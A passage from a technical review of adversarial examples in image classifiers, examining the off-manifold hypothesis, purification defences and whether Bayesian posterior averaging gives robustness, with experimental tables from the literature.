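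They repeated the measurement on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters whose true manifold is unknown, so they approximated the manifold around each image with the flat subspace spanned by its 50 nearest neighbours. The attacker's changes were again almost at right angles to this subspace.

A right angle is weak evidence in so many dimensions, because an attack that had nothing to do with the manifold would give nearly the same result. A change in a random direction in 784 dimensions has about 99.6% of its length perpendicular to a six-dimensional surface, and about 97% perpendicular to a 50-dimensional one. The measurement establishes that adversarial examples lie off the manifold, but it doesn't show whether the attack favours normal directions more than chance would.

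### Likelihood under a generative model

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, measured probability instead of distance. They trained a PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, on clean CIFAR-10 images, and multiplied its predicted probabilities to get a likelihood for each whole image. They then attacked a ResNet, a standard deep image classifier, at a radius of 8/255. Attacked images typically had likelihoods several orders of magnitude below those of clean ones, although the PixelCNN was trained without the classifier or the attacks. The drop was clearest for FGSM and its iterated version, and smaller for two methods that search for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

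Their experiment also contains a control. Random noise of up to 8/255 per pixel pushed images out of the training distribution as well, but did much less harm:

| Change to the image, up to 8/255 per pixel | ResNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| Random noise | 87% |
| FGSM | 15% |
| Iterated FGSM | 0% |

Leaving the manifold is therefore not enough to fool a classifier, which rules out the idea that classifiers fail on any image unlike their training data. This is still consistent with the argument about steep normal slopes, because a random change in 3,072 dimensions typically has only about 2% of its length along any given direction, so it barely moves the image in the steep direction that an attacker follows.

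An image can be adversarial without having low likelihood under a generative model. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes a detector that flags images with low PixelCNN likelihood. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of clean images, it caught 99.7% of ordinary adversarial examples. When the attacker also had access to the PixelCNN, the detector caught none, and some adversarial images scored as more likely than the originals. These scores can't show whether those images were closer to the manifold or whether the PixelCNN, which is a neural network with its own adversarial examples, scored them incorrectly.

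### Errors on the manifold

An attacker who changes the latent code instead of the pixels never leaves the manifold. Stutz and colleagues used this to construct on-manifold adversarial examples, by solving

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta),\, y,\, w\big)$$

where $\zeta$ is the change to the latent code and $\eta$ its budget. On FONTS the result is the same letter at a slightly different angle, size or position. For real images they trained a separate generative model for each class, so that the decoded image should keep its label. On EMNIST an attack might remove the tail of an 8, and on Fashion-MNIST the collar of a pullover. These examples were significantly harder to find than ordinary ones.

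Stutz and colleagues call on-manifold adversarial examples generalisation errors. An on-manifold image has positive probability under the data distribution, so it could have appeared in the test set, and a mistake on it is the same kind that test error counts. As evidence, they increased the training set from 250 images to 40,000 and found that test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together. The success rate of ordinary pixel attacks hardly changed, except for networks trained on attacked images. More data corrects the network where the data lie but leaves its slopes normal to the manifold unchanged.

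However, a classifier can make on-manifold errors that don't show up in its test error, as Gilmer and colleagues found with their concentric spheres. The task is to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They then ran what they call the manifold attack, a version of PGD that rescales the point to its original length after each step, so that it stays on its own sphere and its true class cannot change. The attack found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

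A simpler network, whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid, suggests how such errors arise. Trained on a million points, it also made no mistakes on 20 million new ones, but its boundary was on the wrong side of one of the spheres along more than half of its 500 axes. A random point has components along all the axes, so the errors average out, but an attacker can move towards a single axis where the boundary is wrong. With unlimited training data, the same network learned a boundary with no errors.

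Gilmer and colleagues' bound on the distance to the nearest error depends only on the error rate and the dimension. If a model classifies a share $p$ of the inner sphere correctly, with $p$ at least one half, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of order

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of input dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The errors are furthest from everything else when they form a single cap around one pole. In high dimensions, though, almost all of a sphere's area lies close to its equator, so even a cap with 1% of the area reaches nearly that far down. Taking the expression at face value for 500 dimensions, a 1% error rate puts the nearest error about 0.10 away on average. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only doubles that, to 0.21. Three quite different networks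 came close to the bound.

This is a counterexample to any claim that adversarial examples must lie off the manifold. But the spheres are very unlike image data because they have only one normal direction at each point. The attack also stopped finding errors when the space had fewer than 100 dimensions.

Gilmer and colleagues found that a similar bound could not explain MNIST. They constructed a set of inputs that contains 1% of the digits but is 6.59 away from a digit on average, so a 1% error rate doesn't force errors to be close. A convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away on average. They also constructed a set bounded by a flat cut across a direction in which digits barely vary. It contains about 0.01% of the digits but is only 0.084 away from them on average. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries would produce a set like this, which contains almost no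 natural images but lies close to almost all of them.

### A task with a known generating process

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, designed a task that is closer to vision than the spheres but equally well controlled. The classifier has to decide whether a curve in a 60 by 60 pixel image crosses itself. A program draws each image from 100 points along the curve, so the manifold has at most 200 dimensions in a 3,600-dimensional pixel space. The program can also recompute the true label after any change to the latent code. The classes can meet, as they do in real data when a 7 looks like a 1, whereas Stutz and colleagues had to keep each class on its own manifold to preserve the label.

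Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet on 66 million images without repeating any, and it reached 98.75% accuracy on new ones. They then attacked it in the latent space, which keeps the images on the manifold. They tried nine attack sizes, and the most damaging lowered accuracy to 94.8%. A PGD attack in pixel space with a 2-norm of 0.15, which is very hard to see, lowered it to 12.86%. The on-manifold attack therefore caused less than a tenth of the accuracy loss that the pixel-space attack did.

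Kindermans and Staats estimated how far each image was, in latent space, from one with a different true label. Only 6% of ordinary images were within the smallest distance they tested, compared with 53% of the test images the network misclassified. The errors from latent attacks also tended to be close to an image with a different true label, and they look ambiguous to people, whereas the pixel attack worked on almost any image, including ones that are easy for people to classify.

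To test the cause, Kindermans and Staats then extended the manifold by training a new network on the same images with random noise added to every pixel. The noise had a typical length of 4.8, so an attack of length 0.15 stays well inside the cloud of noisy training images. Accuracy under that attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and they conclude that the off-manifold hypothesis explains 92% of the successful attacks. That reading is generous, because training on noise flattens a network's response in every direction and so should also help if steep slopes are the cause, with or without a manifold.

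Doubling the resolution is a better test of codimension, because it quadruples the number of pixels while the curves stay the same. The network's accuracy on new images rose to 99.59%, and the worst latent attack reduced it only to 98.62%. But the additional normal directions made attacks on the pixels more effective.

The experiment used about 55 times as many images as ImageNet contains, all with exact labels. Kindermans and Staats acknowledge that earlier attempts to use noise training as a defence on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet worked much less well. They expect noise training to become harder as the number of dimensions grows, because the volume around the manifold that the noise has to cover grows quickly.

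### Photographs and learned manifolds

For photographs, the manifold has to be learned, and the results are harder to interpret. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compares attacks on the latent codes of generative models with ordinary PGD. It tests networks with ordinary training, networks trained on PGD images, and networks trained on images from the latent attack. The table gives each network's accuracy after each attack.

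| Dataset | Training | PGD on pixels | PGD on latent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| MNIST | On PGD images | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| MNIST | On latent-attack images | 2.1% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | On PGD images | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | On latent-attack images | 3.2% | 26.7% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet | On PGD images | 38.9% | 7.2% |
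| ImageNet | On latent-attack images | 0.03% | 27.5% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones against both ordinary networks and networks trained on attacked images. For ordinary networks, their results support this only on CIFAR-10, where the difference is two percentage points. Against networks trained on PGD images, the on-manifold (latent-space) attack is much stronger, but nothing limits how far it changes the pixels, so it can go well beyond the radius those networks were trained to resist. There is better evidence that the two weaknesses are separate, because training against either attack gave little or no protection from the other.

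To compare attacks of equal size, Xiao and colleagues also confined a 2-norm attack to particular directions in pixel space, ranked by how much the CIFAR-10 images of a class vary along them. An ordinary network's accuracy was about 5% under an unrestricted attack, 12% when the attack could use only the 500 directions with the most variation, and 22% when it could use only the 500 with the least. If high variation means on-manifold, this counts against the geometric explanation. But Pope and colleagues estimate the dimension of the CIFAR-10 manifold at 13 to 26, which would make almost all of the 500 high-variation directions normal to the manifold at any given image. Knowing that a large flat subspace contains a curved surface gives little information about the surface's direction at any one point.

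The paper's theory suggests the opposite of its main claim. For Gaussian data that fill only a flat subspace, the paper proves that an unrestricted attack concentrates on the directions in which the data don't vary. Such an attack can raise the loss without limit, while an attack inside the subspace raises it by a finite amount.

Generative models have since improved, and attackers can now produce adversarial images from scratch. *NatADiff* (2025) steers a diffusion model towards the region where two classes meet. For 12 pairs of ImageNet classes, the resulting images formed clusters between the two classes in a classifier's feature space. They are more like the ambiguous curves of Kindermans and Staats than a photograph with faint noise added. Whether a point between two clusters of photographs is on the manifold depends on whether such a photograph could exist, which we can't determine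 from the feature space.

In every test on photographs, the learned manifold can be too loose or too tight. If it is too loose, it contains images that no camera would produce, and some off-manifold errors count as on-manifold. Stutz and colleagues saw signs of this on a dataset of faces, where most of their on-manifold examples were not very realistic. A manifold that is too tight leaves out real photographs, so some on-manifold errors count as off-manifold. Where the true manifold lies is also partly a matter of definition, since lenses and image compression add faint patterns to real photographs.

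### Perturbations that carry class information

A different objection comes from a relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which a second network learned the ordinary classes from attacked images with wrong labels. The attacker's changes must therefore have contained real information about the classes.

Whether this conflicts with the off-manifold account depends on where the steep slopes come from. In the earlier example of the line in the plane, the data have $x_2 = 0$ and the classifier has an irrelevant weight of 10 on $x_2$. An attacker moves the positive point (1, 0) to (1, −0.5) and the negative point (−1, 0) to (−1, 0.5), and the classifier now assigns both to the wrong class. A second linear classifier, trained from zero weights on the moved points with these wrong labels, learns a negative weight on $x_1$ and a positive one on $x_2$. On the original data, where $x_2$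 is zero, it gets every point wrong.

If the manifold were flat and the steep slopes were accidents of initialisation, the experiment should have failed. Its success suggests, as transfer attacks do, that the slopes partly reflect the data. The directions an attacker uses would then be ones in which natural images differ slightly between classes. Shamir and colleagues instead explain the result by the second network's boundary settling near the first one's, which avoids this conclusion but requires a boundary that bends around the data.

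None of this contradicts the measurements that place adversarial examples off the manifold. Adversarial examples also don't require hidden class patterns. Kindermans and Staats are confident that their program introduces no spurious correlations, yet the pixel attack still defeated their network. They don't regard their results as a refutation of Ilyas and colleagues, because some errors far from any true change of label remained.

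The effect of Bayesian averaging depends more on where the slopes come from than on exactly where the images lie. Slopes left over from random initial weights could differ between the networks in a posterior, but all the networks would share slopes learned from the data.

### Moving images back to the manifold

If adversarial examples work because they are off the manifold, moving an image back onto it before classifying it should undo the attack. Purification defences try to do this, so they also test the hypothesis.

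Song and colleagues' version, PixelDefend, replaces each pixel value in turn with the most probable value under the PixelCNN within 16/255 of the original. Against the strongest of their attacks at 8/255, it raised the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet from 0% to 46%, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%. Those attacks targeted only the classifier. When Song and colleagues tried to attack the purifier and classifier together, the gradient vanished in the long chain of PixelCNN steps and the attack returned the original images unchanged. They took this as a sign that such adversarial examples are hard to find, but gradient masking can also cause an attack to fail this way.

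Defense-GAN, from 2018, projects the input onto the images that a trained generator can produce. Kindermans and Staats report that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated this kind of defence the same year. Kindermans and Staats think the idea was sound but the learned manifolds were not good enough. Their own results make that plausible, but the same explanation could be given for any purifier that fails, so no such failure could count against the off-manifold hypothesis.

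Diffusion models describe natural images far better, so they test the idea more fairly. The best-known method, DiffPure, adds random noise to the input and uses the diffusion model to remove it. Its developers reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025) reports that two later evaluations with better gradients found about 46%, and another that controlled the randomness found 16.8%.

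Yuezhang and Wei found that purification moved attacked images further from the originals. An attack moved CIFAR-10 images a 2-norm distance of about 1.08 from the originals, and purification increased that to 3.64. A common measure of visual similarity also got worse, so purification did not bring back the clean images. The same happened with other attacks, other ways of sampling from the diffusion model, and ImageNet. Much of the movement comes from the noise that purification adds, which changes the output about 170 times as much, in variance, as the attacker's change does.

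That randomness also hides the gradient. An attacker computes the attack with one draw of noise, and the defence then classifies the image with another. Attacks computed with two different draws had a correlation of only 0.08. Averaging gradients over many draws, the usual remedy, raised the correlation with the best attack only to 0.17. When Yuezhang and Wei used the same noise for the attack and the test, robust accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10, and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet at 4/255. A real attacker wouldn't know the noise in advance, so researchers still dispute whether using the same noise is the right way to measure security. It is the right way to test the hypothesis, because it isolates the effect of the purification from that of the randomness.

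The remaining benefit is real but modest. With the noise fixed, the diffusion model brings slightly different inputs much closer together, and the more it shrinks these differences, the more robust the classifier becomes. In the standard method, 10 steps of noise shrank random changes to 55% of their length and gave 0.1% robust accuracy, while 150 steps shrank them to 20% and gave 35.3%. Shrinking a change makes it less harmful whatever its direction, so this trend would appear even if the manifold played no role. The evidence specific to the manifold comes from Yuezhang and Wei's analysis of direction, which found that the model mainly shrinks changes that leave the manifold and largely preserves changes along it.

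If the off-manifold account fully explained adversarial examples, a perfect projection would have brought robust accuracy close to the system's 86% accuracy on clean images. The shortfall doesn't refute the account, because the projection is far from perfect. At the setting that gave 23.7% robust accuracy, about 23% of a random change survives purification, so a change of 8/255 becomes equivalent to one of 1.8/255. Song and colleagues' ordinary ResNet, a different network, kept only 10% accuracy under an iterated attack of 2/255. What purification leaves behind could therefore be enough to cause most of the remaining errors.

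## Should a Bayesian network become uncertain off the manifold?

Purification needs a model of the manifold to move an attacked image back onto it. A Bayesian network would not need one if the networks in its posterior naturally disagreed off the manifold. Bayes' rule gives a reason to expect this disagreement, because any feature of the weights that does not affect the likelihood of the training labels keeps its full prior distribution, whereas ordinary training leaves it at one arbitrary value.

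### A random slope in the plane

In the line example, the data lie on $x_2 = 0$, the logit is $4x_1 + a\,x_2$, and no training point constrains $a$. Suppose $a$ has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Its posterior is then the same distribution. At the point $(1, s)$, the logit varies between networks with mean 4 and standard deviation $10|s|$:

| Point | Mean probability of the right class | Share of networks that are wrong | Right-class probability with $a = -10$ |
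|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.98 | 0% | 0.98 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.77 | 21% | 0.27 |
| (1, 2) | 0.58 | 42% | below 0.001 |

The single network with $a = -10$ is already wrong at (1, 0.5), and its confidence in the wrong class rises as the point moves further out, while the average loses confidence. About two-thirds of the average's entropy at (1, 0.5) is epistemic.

The mean probability never falls below one half, however far the point moves in the $x_2$ direction. The logits are spread symmetrically around 4, so those above zero always outweigh those below. The average therefore has a vertical decision boundary at $x_1 = 0$, and an attacker has to move the point a distance of 1 along the manifold to cross it. A single network with $a = 0$ has the same boundary, but it remains 98% confident at every point in the table.

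Adding normal directions doesn't make the average less robust. With a hundred normal directions, each with its own random weight, a typical network from the posterior misclassifies an input only 0.04 away. The direction of that input is specific to the network, and the average is still 98% confident after a step of 0.04 in any normal direction.

This protection requires the full posterior. If the defender averages only ten draws from it and the attacker knows them, a step of 0.2 against their average slope cuts the mean probability of the right class to about 0.2, whereas the full posterior would still give it 0.92 at the same point.

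The prior alone determines how quickly confidence falls away from the line. With a prior standard deviation of 1 instead of 10, the model average would still be 98% confident at (1, 0.5), and no training point on the line could show which standard deviation is better.

### A theorem about ideal networks

In *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith (2018) ask what would make a Bayesian classifier immune to attack. They count an input as adversarial only if the model is confident about it. Such an input is either an image that the model classifies confidently despite its being far from all the data, or the result of a small change that switches the model from one confident prediction to another. With two classes, "confident" means that the model gives one class a probability above $1-\tau$, for a threshold $\tau$ such as 0.1.

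One of their two conditions concerns symmetry. The model's output must not change under any transformation that preserves the true label, such as shifting a digit slightly. The proof therefore treats all transformed versions of each training image as part of the training set. The model must give the right class a probability of exactly 1 on every point in this enlarged set.

The output is continuous, so each of these points has a small ball around it in which the model remains confident of the same class. The other condition is that epistemic uncertainty must be high everywhere outside these balls:

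$$I(y; w) > H(\tau)$$

Here $H(\tau)$ is the entropy of a two-class prediction with probabilities $\tau$ and $1-\tau$, which is 0.47 bits for $\tau = 0.1$.

The theorem follows from two cases. An input inside a ball gets the correct label, which is that of the training point at the ball's centre. Outside the balls, total entropy is at least as large as epistemic uncertainty, so it exceeds $H(\tau)$. Neither class can then reach a probability of $1-\tau$, so the model is unsure.

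No continuous model with two classes can satisfy the uncertainty condition as literally stated, because entropy can't jump from below $H(\tau)$ inside a ball to above it at the edge. This is easy to fix, since the proof needs only the total entropy outside the balls to be at least $H(\tau)$. But the revised condition assumes most of the conclusion. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they haven't proved any such network exists, and they note that some architectures and priors will never produce one.

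The symmetry condition rules out trivial solutions such as a nearest-neighbour classifier that rejects anything not almost identical to a training image. That classifier would have no adversarial examples, but it would be useless. Gal and Smith call the share of valid inputs a model accepts its coverage, and illustrate it with Gilmer and colleagues' concentric spheres. A Bayesian network with no built-in symmetry should be unsure about most of each sphere, because a finite training set leaves most of it empty. If rotating the input never changes the network's output, one training point per sphere is enough to cover both.

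Even if both conditions hold, the theorem guarantees less than robust accuracy requires. If an attack makes the model call an image of a 7 a 1 with 60% probability, Gal and Smith don't consider the image adversarial, but it still counts as an error in robust accuracy. Their guarantee is useful if the system can decline to answer and the model's uncertainty can be used to detect attacks.

### Digits with a known density

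To see whether a real Bayesian network comes close to these conditions, Gal and Smith built a dataset called Manifold MNIST. They trained a generative model that compresses each MNIST digit to a point in a plane and decodes any point in the plane into an image. They kept the points for the digits 0, 1 and 4, put a small Gaussian bump on each, and added up the bumps to get a known probability density. They then decoded 5,000 random samples from this density to make a training set.

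The first experiment used an ordinary small convolutional network. As a gradient attack changed an image of a digit, the image's density under the generating process fell, even while the digit still looked much the same. This agrees with the other evidence that attacks move images off the manifold.

They then sampled the same architecture with HMC and measured its epistemic uncertainty on images decoded from a regular grid over the plane. Uncertainty was high where density was low, and the correlation was strong. But every decoded image lies on the decoder's two-dimensional surface, so the correlation shows only that the network is unsure about odd or ambiguous shapes on that surface, not what happens when pixel changes take an image off it, as an attack does.

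The attack experiment tests that more directly. Gal and Smith used a momentum version of iterated FGSM that had won a 2017 attack competition. They drew a fresh network from the HMC posterior for each gradient, so that the attacker couldn't tailor the change to a fixed set of draws. As a control, they added random noise of the same maximum size. Gal and Smith report how often each changed the label:

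| Maximum change per pixel | HMC, attack | HMC, noise | Ordinary network, attack | Ordinary network, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 52% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 97% | 3% |

The attack did little more damage to the HMC average than noise did. At 0.2, the average's predictions on attacked images had an entropy of 0.59, compared with 0.03 for the ordinary network, which was confidently wrong. The line example predicts both results. But this was a single attack method that used one random network per step, so it may have failed because its gradients were noisy or cancelled out, not because adversarial examples were lacking.

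Bayesian averaging does less well in the noise columns. Random noise at 0.2 changed 23% of the HMC average's labels but only 3% of the ordinary network's. This noise isn't chosen to fool either network, so the HMC average is more fragile off the manifold, even though it resists the attack better. In the line example, by contrast, noise in the normal direction would never change the average's label.

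Gal and Smith also compared HMC with MC dropout on real MNIST digits. The two methods' uncertainty estimates were correlated, but dropout had "holes", areas far from any training image where its epistemic uncertainty dropped to zero but HMC's did not. To exploit these holes, Gal and Smith searched a grid over the plane for the points furthest from the data where dropout was still certain, and decoded those points into images. This gradient-free search produced meaningless images that the dropout network classified with over 90% confidence in 76% of cases, compared with 60% for FGSM, although they generated only 15 images.

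Averaging several dropout networks trained from different starting points filled some of the holes in their uncertainty. Using four networks reduced the momentum attack's success rate from 37% to 26% at radius 0.1, and from 91% to 79% at radius 0.175. Gal and Smith concluded that the main obstacle is inference, because practical approximations don't become uncertain quickly enough away from the data.

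### Bayesian spheres

*Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (2018) tested several kinds of inference on the concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. Its model was much simpler than a neural network. The model computes a weighted sum of the squared coordinates, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 adjustable axes. The correct boundary is a sphere, for which all the weights are equal. Bekasov and Murray trained the model on only 1,000 points.

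The attacker stays on the sphere and looks for the point where the model gives the wrong class the highest probability. The experiment therefore tests uncertainty in parts of the manifold that the training data don't cover, and does not directly test points off it. The reference method was Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the family of samplers that includes HMC. The bootstrap ensemble averages models trained on random resamples of the data, and the Laplace approximation fits a bell curve to the peak of the posterior.

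| Method | Mean probability of the right class on new points | Wrong-class probability at the attacked point | Same points, fresh draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regularised model | 1.000 | 0.999 | |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.501 | 0.499 | |
| Variational inference | 0.991 | 0.606 | 0.516 |
| MCMC | 0.976 | 0.558 | 0.205 |
| MCMC with a shared-mean prior | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.301 |

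The regularised model classifies essentially every new point correctly, but an attacker can find a point where it is almost certain of the wrong class. MCMC reduces that certainty to 0.558 while remaining confident on ordinary points. The Laplace approximation is even less confident under attack, but only because its predictions are close to 50/50 everywhere, including on ordinary points.

The last column shows how much the attack depended on the particular models in the average. Bekasov and Murray attacked an average of 1,000 MCMC draws, then evaluated the same points with new draws, and the probability of the wrong class fell to 0.205. The attack had mostly exploited errors specific to those 1,000 draws, much as it did with the ten draws on the line. Fresh draws made almost no difference to the bootstrap ensemble, whose members share the same mistakes however many there are.

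The shared-mean prior treats the 500 weights as scattered around a common value that the model learns, so the model can learn that the boundary is nearly a sphere. This prior restored full confidence on new points, and even the worst point the attack found kept the right label. Accurate sampling alone had still left the worst point slightly on the wrong side, so the result supports Gal and Smith's symmetry condition. Bekasov and Murray chose this prior because they already knew the true boundary was a sphere.

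### Near and far

Nobody knows the full set of label-preserving transformations for photographs. Gal and Smith accept this and offer low test error as indirect evidence that a network has learned the important ones. They argue that a classifier with zero expected error must respect every such transformation almost everywhere. But on the spheres, an attacker found errors too rare for test error to reveal, so low test error isn't reassuring.

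A network can also be uncertain about strange inputs without being uncertain within an attack's radius. Bayesian networks do well at being uncertain about strange inputs. Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC networks were good at detecting out-of-distribution images, those from a different source than the training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) found that Bayesian scores beat the corresponding non-Bayesian ones when they trained on at most 5,000 MNIST or CIFAR-10 images.

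An ordinary ReLU network, whose units output zero for negative inputs, becomes arbitrarily confident as one multiplies an image by ever larger numbers. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that a Gaussian distribution over the weights keeps this confidence below a fixed limit. In the line example, the average's confidence approaches 0.79 as the input moves outward from the origin through (1, 0.5), because that is the share of networks that are right in that direction. The limit applies at infinite distance, so it does not constrain confidence after a change of 8/255.

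A test image is already some distance from the nearest training image, and an attack hardly changes that distance. On Gilmer and colleagues' inner sphere, where a new point might be 1.25 from its nearest training point, a step of 0.18 at right angles to the line between them increases the distance only to 1.26. A model whose uncertainty depends on distance alone can't accept the new point and reject the attacked one. To separate them, a model's uncertainty must also depend on which directions the data vary in, and Gal and Smith rely on the symmetry condition for this.

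D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, go further and argue that even exact Bayesian inference doesn't necessarily make a model uncertain away from the data. If a model class contains just two functions that differ everywhere, a few observations are enough to rule one out, and the model is then certain everywhere, even where it has no data. A neural network is much more flexible, but whether its uncertainty grows away from the data still depends on which functions its prior makes likely.

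D'Angelo and Henning avoided sampling error by studying infinitely wide networks, for which exact inference is possible because the prior becomes a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions defined by how strongly the outputs at any two inputs are correlated. If that correlation fades with distance, uncertainty returns to its prior level away from the data. But for common architectures, they found that uncertainty did not follow the distribution of the training data. HMC on finite networks gave results consistent with this. They also suspect a trade-off, since a prior that helps a network generalise well to new inputs can make it overconfident on inputs where it should be uncertain.

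An attacker can also cause confident errors. *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018) constructs inputs that a Gaussian process classifier gets wrong with high confidence and low uncertainty. Bayesian neural networks misclassify the same inputs.

### Dead pixels

The most serious objection to averaging starts from the same unconstrained weights as the case for it. In an earlier, large HMC study, Izmailov and colleagues found that the networks that detected unfamiliar images well were surprisingly inaccurate on corrupted ones. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traces this inaccuracy to directions in which the training data don't vary.

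The corner pixels of MNIST images are always zero, so the first-layer weight on such a pixel can't affect the likelihood. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the other weights, its posterior is exactly its prior, and each HMC draw gives it a random value from that prior. Adding noise to a test image makes the corner pixels nonzero, so these random weights change the first layer's output and disturb every later layer.

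By contrast, training a single network with weight decay moves its weights toward the peak of the posterior. For a weight that the data don't constrain, this is the peak of the prior, at zero, so dead pixels don't affect the network's output even when they become nonzero. Izmailov and colleagues prove the same for any direction in which all the training images have the same value, including every direction normal to a flat manifold. For convolutional networks, the result applies to the small patches that the first layer processes.

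They checked this on MNIST. Along directions in which the digits barely vary, the HMC weights had almost exactly their prior distribution, while the single network's were near zero. Noise in the 50 directions of lowest variance badly hurt the HMC average but not the single network. The two were about equally robust to noise in the 50 directions of highest variance.

The cost in accuracy can be large. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, the HMC average of a ResNet-20 scored 44% and the single network 69%, although the average was five points better on clean images. The fully connected MNIST network shows the same pattern:

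| MNIST test images | One regularised network | HMC average | Mean-field VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 98.2% | 97.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% | 68.9% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% | 82.2% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 34.8% | 47.7% |

Mean-field VI handles noise much better than HMC because it approximates the posterior less accurately. It treats the weights as independent, so it can't leave one combination of them free while the data determine the others. Deep ensembles and MC dropout stay close to ordinary training, which drives unused weights towards zero. The methods that are practical for large networks therefore avoid much of the accuracy loss, but they also lose some of the off-manifold disagreement that was supposed to protect against attacks.

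Izmailov and colleagues argue that uncertainty doesn't excuse a Bayesian network's poor performance on corrupted images, because a good model shouldn't become uncertain about an image that is only slightly unusual and still easy to recognise. Attacked images fit this description. Izmailov and colleagues also found that HMC's probabilities were better than the single network's on average but much worse than a deep ensemble's under heavy corruption. For impulse noise and pixelation at the highest level, HMC's probabilities were worse even than the single network's.

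These corruptions are mostly much larger than an attack, as Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge. Their Gaussian noise on MNIST had a standard deviation of 3. The effect of a smaller change depends on its length and on the prior. With pixels from 0 to 1, the largest change an attacker can make under the usual MNIST budget has length 8.4. If that change is entirely perpendicular to the manifold and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, one of their settings, it shifts a first-layer neuron's input by a random amount with standard deviation 0.84. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the maximum length is 1.7 and the shift's standard deviation is only 0.17.

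### Why the line example came out better

In the line example, $a$ was as random as any dead-pixel weight, but the average still kept the right label everywhere to the right of the origin because the logit there is linear in $a$. Positive and negative values of $a$ push the logit equally far in opposite directions, so its mean doesn't move. Izmailov and colleagues likewise prove that in Bayesian linear regression, a step off the data subspace increases the uncertainty but leaves the mean prediction equal to that of the single regularised model.

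A ReLU unit breaks this symmetry because it passes positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the training data are a positive point at (1, 0) and a negative one at (−1, 0), and that the network has 100 hidden neurons:

$$z = 4 - \frac{8}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} \max(0,\, -x_1 + c_i x_2)$$

The logit is 4 at the positive point and −4 at the negative one, whatever the weights $c_i$ are. If each $c_i$ has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and the positive point is moved to (1, 0.5), each neuron's input becomes −1 plus a random term with standard deviation 5. Neurons with negative inputs still output zero, but those with positive inputs can have large outputs, so the average output rises from 0 to about 1.5 and the logit falls to about −8.

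The sum over 100 neurons varies little from one network to another, so practically every network in the posterior makes the same confident error at (1, 0.5). Averaging them neither corrects the label nor makes the prediction uncertain. The error appears once $x_2$ shifts by about 0.23 in either direction, so random noise can cause it as easily as an attacker can. The regularised network, with every $c_i$ at zero, keeps the logit at 4.

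Random weights off the manifold can thus produce disagreement or a shared error, depending on how the network combines them. A real network has many layers and many normal directions, and the Bayesian argument does not guarantee that disagreement will dominate. The HMC network's high predictive entropy on Gal and Smith's attacked images suggests that it often does. But plain noise also damaged the same network's performance, which suggests that shifted predictions matter as well.

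To fix this, Izmailov and colleagues use a prior that gives the first-layer weights little variance in directions in which the training images barely vary. On MNIST with Gaussian noise, this prior raised the accuracy of an HMC average of convolutional networks from 32.7% to 58.3%. It works by making the networks in the posterior ignore those directions, which also removes the disagreement between their predictions when an input moves along them. In the line example, this prior would shrink the spread of $a$ towards zero, and the average would be 98% confident at (1, 2).

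## Why might averaging over the posterior cancel the attacker's gradient?

The cancellation argument requires only that the sampled networks' slopes normal to the manifold average to zero. An attacker who follows the gradient of the average then has no reason to leave the manifold. That condition is weaker than the one in the uncertainty argument, which requires the networks to disagree about the label of an attacked image.

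To attack a Bayesian network with FGSM, the attacker averages the loss gradients of $M$ draws and takes the sign of the result:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\nabla_x L(x, y, w_i)\Big)$$

In the line example, where the logit is $4x_1 + a\,x_2$, an attack on the network with $a = 10$ lowers $x_2$, and an attack on the network with $a = -10$ raises it. Both networks have the same output at (1, 0), so their loss gradients in the $x_2$ direction are equal and opposite. A prior symmetric around zero gives the two networks equal weight, so the $x_2$ gradients cancel when averaged over the whole posterior.

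### Pairs of opposite networks

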